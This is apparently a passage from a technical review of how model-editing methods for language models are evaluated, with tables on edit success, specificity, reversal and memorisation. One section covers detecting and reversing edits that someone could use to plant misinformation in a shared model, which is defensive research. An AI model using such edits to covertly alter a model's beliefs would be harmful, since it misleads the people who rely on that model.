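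| Method | Llama 2, usual test | Llama 2, free answer | Mistral, usual test | Mistral, free answer | Llama 3, usual test | Llama 3, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0% | 61.1% | 100.0% | 56.2% | 100.0% | 56.0% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 90.3% | 54.4% | – | – |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 84.5% | 55.5% | 98.7% | 69.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 85.0% | 56.3% | 96.7% | 64.9% |
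| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 99.1% | 1.8% | 99.9% | 1.8% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 97.9% | 2.4% | 91.0% | 12.1% |

The new questions were not the main reason for the drop, because average success across all methods and models also fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact. The usual test also ranks the methods badly. A model edited with GRACE scores nearly perfectly on it but almost never gives the right answer when it writes freely. These figures are for single edits. After 1,000 edits in sequence, average success was only about 9%.

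Yang and colleagues changed one part of the usual test at a time to find out which parts inflate the scores, using Llama 3 and 3,000 of the questions. Their separate comparisons form a sequence, and each column keeps the changes from the columns before it.

| Method | Usual test | Instructions added | Model continues from its own words | Judged as a whole answer | Model decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
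| FT-M | 100.0% | 93.7% | 80.0% | 75.1% | 52.8% |
| ROME | 98.5% | 93.0% | 85.1% | 78.3% | 55.6% |
| MEMIT | 96.5% | 90.7% | 78.6% | 70.4% | 52.9% |
| GRACE | 99.8% | 41.2% | 3.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| WISE | 90.8% | 83.8% | 59.2% | 48.2% | 10.8% |

For every method except GRACE, the largest drop came when the model had to stop by itself. Many edited models gave the right answer but kept generating text. One wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over, and another answered "April 1st" correctly but added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". This is probably because the edit makes the words of the answer more probable but doesn't train the model to stop after them. The instructions reduced the problem. Without them, FT-M fell from 100% to 20.2% when the model had to stop by itself.

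An answer that repeats Röntgen's name three times still tells the reader who won the prize, whereas a false statement after the right answer could mislead them. The first failure is less serious, but a single success rate doesn't separate the two. Even in the fourth column, which leaves out everything after the expected length, FT-M, ROME and MEMIT score about 20 to 26 points lower than on the usual test.

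### Mentioning the edited subject first

Specificity tests can also miss damage that appears when a prompt mentions both the edited subject and a neighbouring one, as ordinary text often does. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts leave out the edited subject, so they never produce the key that a ROME edit depends on.

In one example from *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to edit GPT-2 medium to place the Louvre in Rome. If the prompt mentioned the Louvre first, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They call this the problem of "loud facts".

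Their benchmark, CounterFact+, puts the edited statement before each neighbourhood prompt. One prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The model should still prefer "French" to "English". The table shows how often models preferred the right answer after a single edit.

| Method | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact+ | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-J, CounterFact+ |
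|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 78% | 52% | 83% | 63% |
| Capped fine-tuning | 71% | 38% | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 76% | 14% | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 77% | 32% | 82% | 40% |

The unedited models also did worse on CounterFact+, perhaps because language models tend to repeat words they have just read. The gap between the edited and unedited models therefore measures the harm better. For ROME in GPT-J, that gap grew from 4 points to 30. Capped fine-tuning did the least damage, but it generalises much less well to paraphrases.

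Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also used the KL divergence to compare the edited and unedited models' probabilities for every possible next token. This can detect changes that comparing two answers would miss, such as the Louvre edit also making "Vatican" more likely. In GPT-J, putting the edited statement before the prompt raised the divergence about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT. They did not test conversations or several edits at once, where an earlier mention of an edited subject could affect much more text.

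### Comparing the model with itself

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, object to measuring specificity against a fixed list of right answers. They asked an unedited Llama 3 model 2,000 of zsRE's unrelated questions, and only about 33% of its answers agreed with the dataset. Even in that third, its wording exactly matched the listed answer just 0.5% of the time, since it might write "MIT" where the dataset has the full name.

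Teacher forcing hides this disagreement. Under it, the model scored 40.6% on questions where its answer matched the dataset's and 37.6% on those where it did not. The score barely depends on whether the model can give the right answer, so it can't be a good measure of whether an edit has damaged the model's knowledge.

Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model's predictions before and after the edit, without any list of answers. Besides the KL divergence, they use the overlap between the k most probable next tokens:

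overlap = | Sₖ(before) ∩ Sₖ(after) | / k

If four of the original top five tokens are still in the top five, the overlap is 80%. This uses the same principle as De Cao and colleagues' check on whether predictions stay the same, but it can measure smaller changes because k is larger.

To test the measure, they wrote 2,000 facts into Llama 3 with MEMIT and varied λ, the constant that protects old keys, over a ten-thousandfold range. On CounterFact, the ordinary neighbourhood score stayed between 87.1% and 89.7%, but the share of questions on which the top token stayed the same fell from 95.4% to 74.1% as the protection weakened.

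The results on zsRE were stranger. With the usual λ, the teacher-forced score was 43.4%, higher than the unedited model's 38.5%, yet the top token was the same as before on only 43.6% of questions. The new measure also reversed a comparison between methods. AlphaEdit scored 45.3% on the old measure and MEMIT 43.3%, but AlphaEdit preserved the top token on only 32.6% of questions, compared with 46.0% for MEMIT. (These edits were in a single batch, whereas AlphaEdit's main advantage had been in long sequences.)

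The overlap probably overstates the loss of knowledge on zsRE. The share of answers that matched the dataset's exact wording rose from 0.2% to 5.2% after the MEMIT edits, which suggests that the edited model had started giving short answers directly. If a model used to begin its answer with "The" and now begins with a name, its top token has changed, but it may not have forgotten anything. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that looking only at the first predicted token misses much of what happens in a longer answer. The measure is therefore better at detecting a change than at showing whether the change is harmful.

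### Detecting and reversing an edit

A successful edit changes what the model answers, but the old fact may still be in the weights. ROME adds a rank-one matrix to one of the model's weight matrices, and anybody who has kept the original weights can undo the edit exactly. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) study how to trace and reverse edits without the original weights or any knowledge of the edited fact. They are concerned that somebody could plant misinformation in a model by editing it and then share the model.

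A rank-one edit leaves a recognisable trace. A system trained on examples of edited matrices could identify the inserted answer from the changed weights alone, with up to 99% accuracy. For kinds of facts that were absent from its training, it was right more than 85% of the time.

Their method for undoing an edit needs no training. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces that can be sorted by size. An edit has to be strong to override the old answer, so much of it tends to end up in the few largest pieces, which the method removes. At the best settings, the model's next token then matched the unedited model's for 94% of facts in GPT-2 XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% in Qwen2.5.

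A repaired model can match the original on one token and still differ later in the sentence. The original Llama 3 continued "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Mets", while the repaired version wrote "for the New York Jets". Reversing the edits did no further harm to Llama 3 on six general language tasks.

Removing the largest pieces of a matrix also helps to show whether somebody has edited it, because the output on unrelated text changes more if they have. As the method removed more pieces, GPT-J produced an average of 2.46 different continuations per text with edited weights and 1.37 with unedited ones. The averages for Llama 3 were closer, at 1.84 and 1.36, so it might be hard to tell whether a single model has been edited.

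### The original fact under the edit

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, argue that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact without overwriting it. They trained a single mask to restore the original answers for many edits by setting selected entries of an edited matrix to zero. They then applied the same mask to edits of other facts from the same ten relations.

Before masking, the edited models preferred the original answer in at most 7.2% of cases. After masking, they preferred it for 68% to 82% of the new test facts, depending on the model and editing method. The original model's top prediction also returned in 60% to 78% of cases. The masks removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in one edited layer.

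This is strong evidence that the old facts survive. The training did not include the test facts, and one fixed mask could hardly contain a separate answer for each of them, so the answers must come from the rest of the model.

Holmov and colleagues also suggest how the edits work. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the edited layer's contribution to the answer about 35 times its normal size. Attention in later layers then passed on much more of this signal, while the later MLP layers behaved much as before. The mask removed the excess attention. With the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

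They conclude that excess attention is necessary for these edits, which seems too strong, since 38% of edits still succeeded. The mask also removes part of the matrix that ROME can use, which could explain some of the drop. The survival of the old fact doesn't depend on this explanation. If many layers can contribute to recalling a fact, as the localisation experiments suggest, changing one of them would leave the others intact.

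Masking lowered GPT-2 XL's perplexity after ROME edits from 44.51 to 25.68, still above the original 17.80, but it raised Llama 3.2's perplexity after MEMIT edits from 10.78 to 12.53. The experiments did not include AlphaEdit or trained editor networks.

Suppressing the old answer may be good enough for someone correcting an outdated fact, although Holmov and colleagues cite research in which adversarial prompts brought old answers back. Suppression is a much bigger problem for someone trying to delete private information. Holmov and colleagues also suggest that it explains why edits have such uneven ripple effects.

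### Invented software packages

Two trials in 2026 applied editing to practical faults that a single new fact can't correct. The first dealt with programming assistants that recommend nonexistent software packages. This is a security risk because an attacker can publish a harmful package under the invented name for people to install.

*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces BOUND, a method that uses gradients to find the five weight matrices that most affect the choice between real and invented package names, then trains small LoRA matrices alongside them. The training objective rewards real packages, penalises invented ones and is meant to keep other predictions the same. Each edit used 50 prompts that had repeatedly produced invented names.

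Across three models, the share of recommended package names that were invented fell from 44.6% to 9.0% on the prompts used for editing, and from 44.2% to 15.3% on new ones. The models still recommended real packages about as often as before, except Qwen3, which did so somewhat less often. Scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, mostly changed by less than two percentage points.

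The ROME results show why real packages must be counted too. In Llama 3.1, ROME cut the share of answers containing an invented name from 83.2% to 15.9% on the edited prompts. But the share containing any real package fell from 81.5% to 1.1%, so the model had mostly stopped making usable recommendations. MEMIT preserved the real packages but removed few of the invented ones. Neither method suits this task well, because the prompts describe a programming problem, with no clear subject and no single right answer.

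BOUND's improvement carried over only partly to other tasks. The share of invented packages fell from 33.4% to 22.0% when the models wrote installation commands, but only from 26.2% to 22.8% when they wrote code, where many programmers would encounter the problem. The tests counted any package that existed as valid, whether or not it was useful for the task.

### Memorised passages

The second trial was an attempt to stop models from reproducing passages of their training text, which may be private or under copyright. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, first had to find passages that a model does reproduce. They found 6,831 candidates in OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, using teacher forcing, where the model predicts each token from the true preceding text. When the model had to continue from its own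 words, it reproduced only 634 of them.

Instead of switching selected neurons off, their method adjusts each neuron's column v of W₂ to make one token of the memorised passage less likely. If the columns of U are the vectors that the model uses to score each token in its vocabulary, Uᵀv shows how much the neuron promotes each one. To change the score of token s by δ and the other scores as little as possible, least squares gives

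Δv = δ(UUᵀ)⁻¹uₛ

This has the same form as C⁻¹k\* in the rank-one edit, with the vocabulary in place of the stored keys. Because the vectors overlap, the intended token usually changes less than requested, and other tokens change too. The method therefore looks for positions in the passage where a small update should have a large effect.

The researchers counted a passage as recoverable if any of 21 attempts, using several ways of generating text, came close to reproducing it.

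| Method | Updates per passage | Still reproduced by the most likely continuation | Recoverable in 21 attempts | Damage where the same words are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method, up to 5 updates | 4.99 | 14.51% | 24.45% | 19.31% |
| New method, up to 20 updates | 19.41 | 1.10% | 2.05% | 53.34% |
| REVS, an earlier method | 376.01 | 12.62% | 32.02% | 4.06% |

REVS looks slightly better than five updates if the test uses only the most likely continuation, and worse if it allows 21 attempts. The main drawback, shown in the last column, is that 20 updates spoiled more than half the tested predictions in other contexts where the same words were correct. General tests hardly showed this damage; with five updates, scores on three standard tasks changed by less than 0.4 percentage points.

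Damage accumulated when edits stayed in the model. After 50 passages with five updates each, perplexity had risen by 1.30 from its original 16.59. After 100, the average rise was 52.88, with a range of 1.51 to 107.65 depending on the order of the edits. REVS raised perplexity by only 2.10 but left 26.0% of the passages recoverable, compared with 3.7% for the new method. On the three other models tested, however, REVS left fewer passages recoverable.

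Hakimi and colleagues used 240 of the 634 passages while developing the method, so its results on OLMo-7B may be somewhat inflated. They do not claim to have removed the underlying information. Their test checks only for nearly the same wording, so a model that revealed a passage's private details in a paraphrase would still pass.
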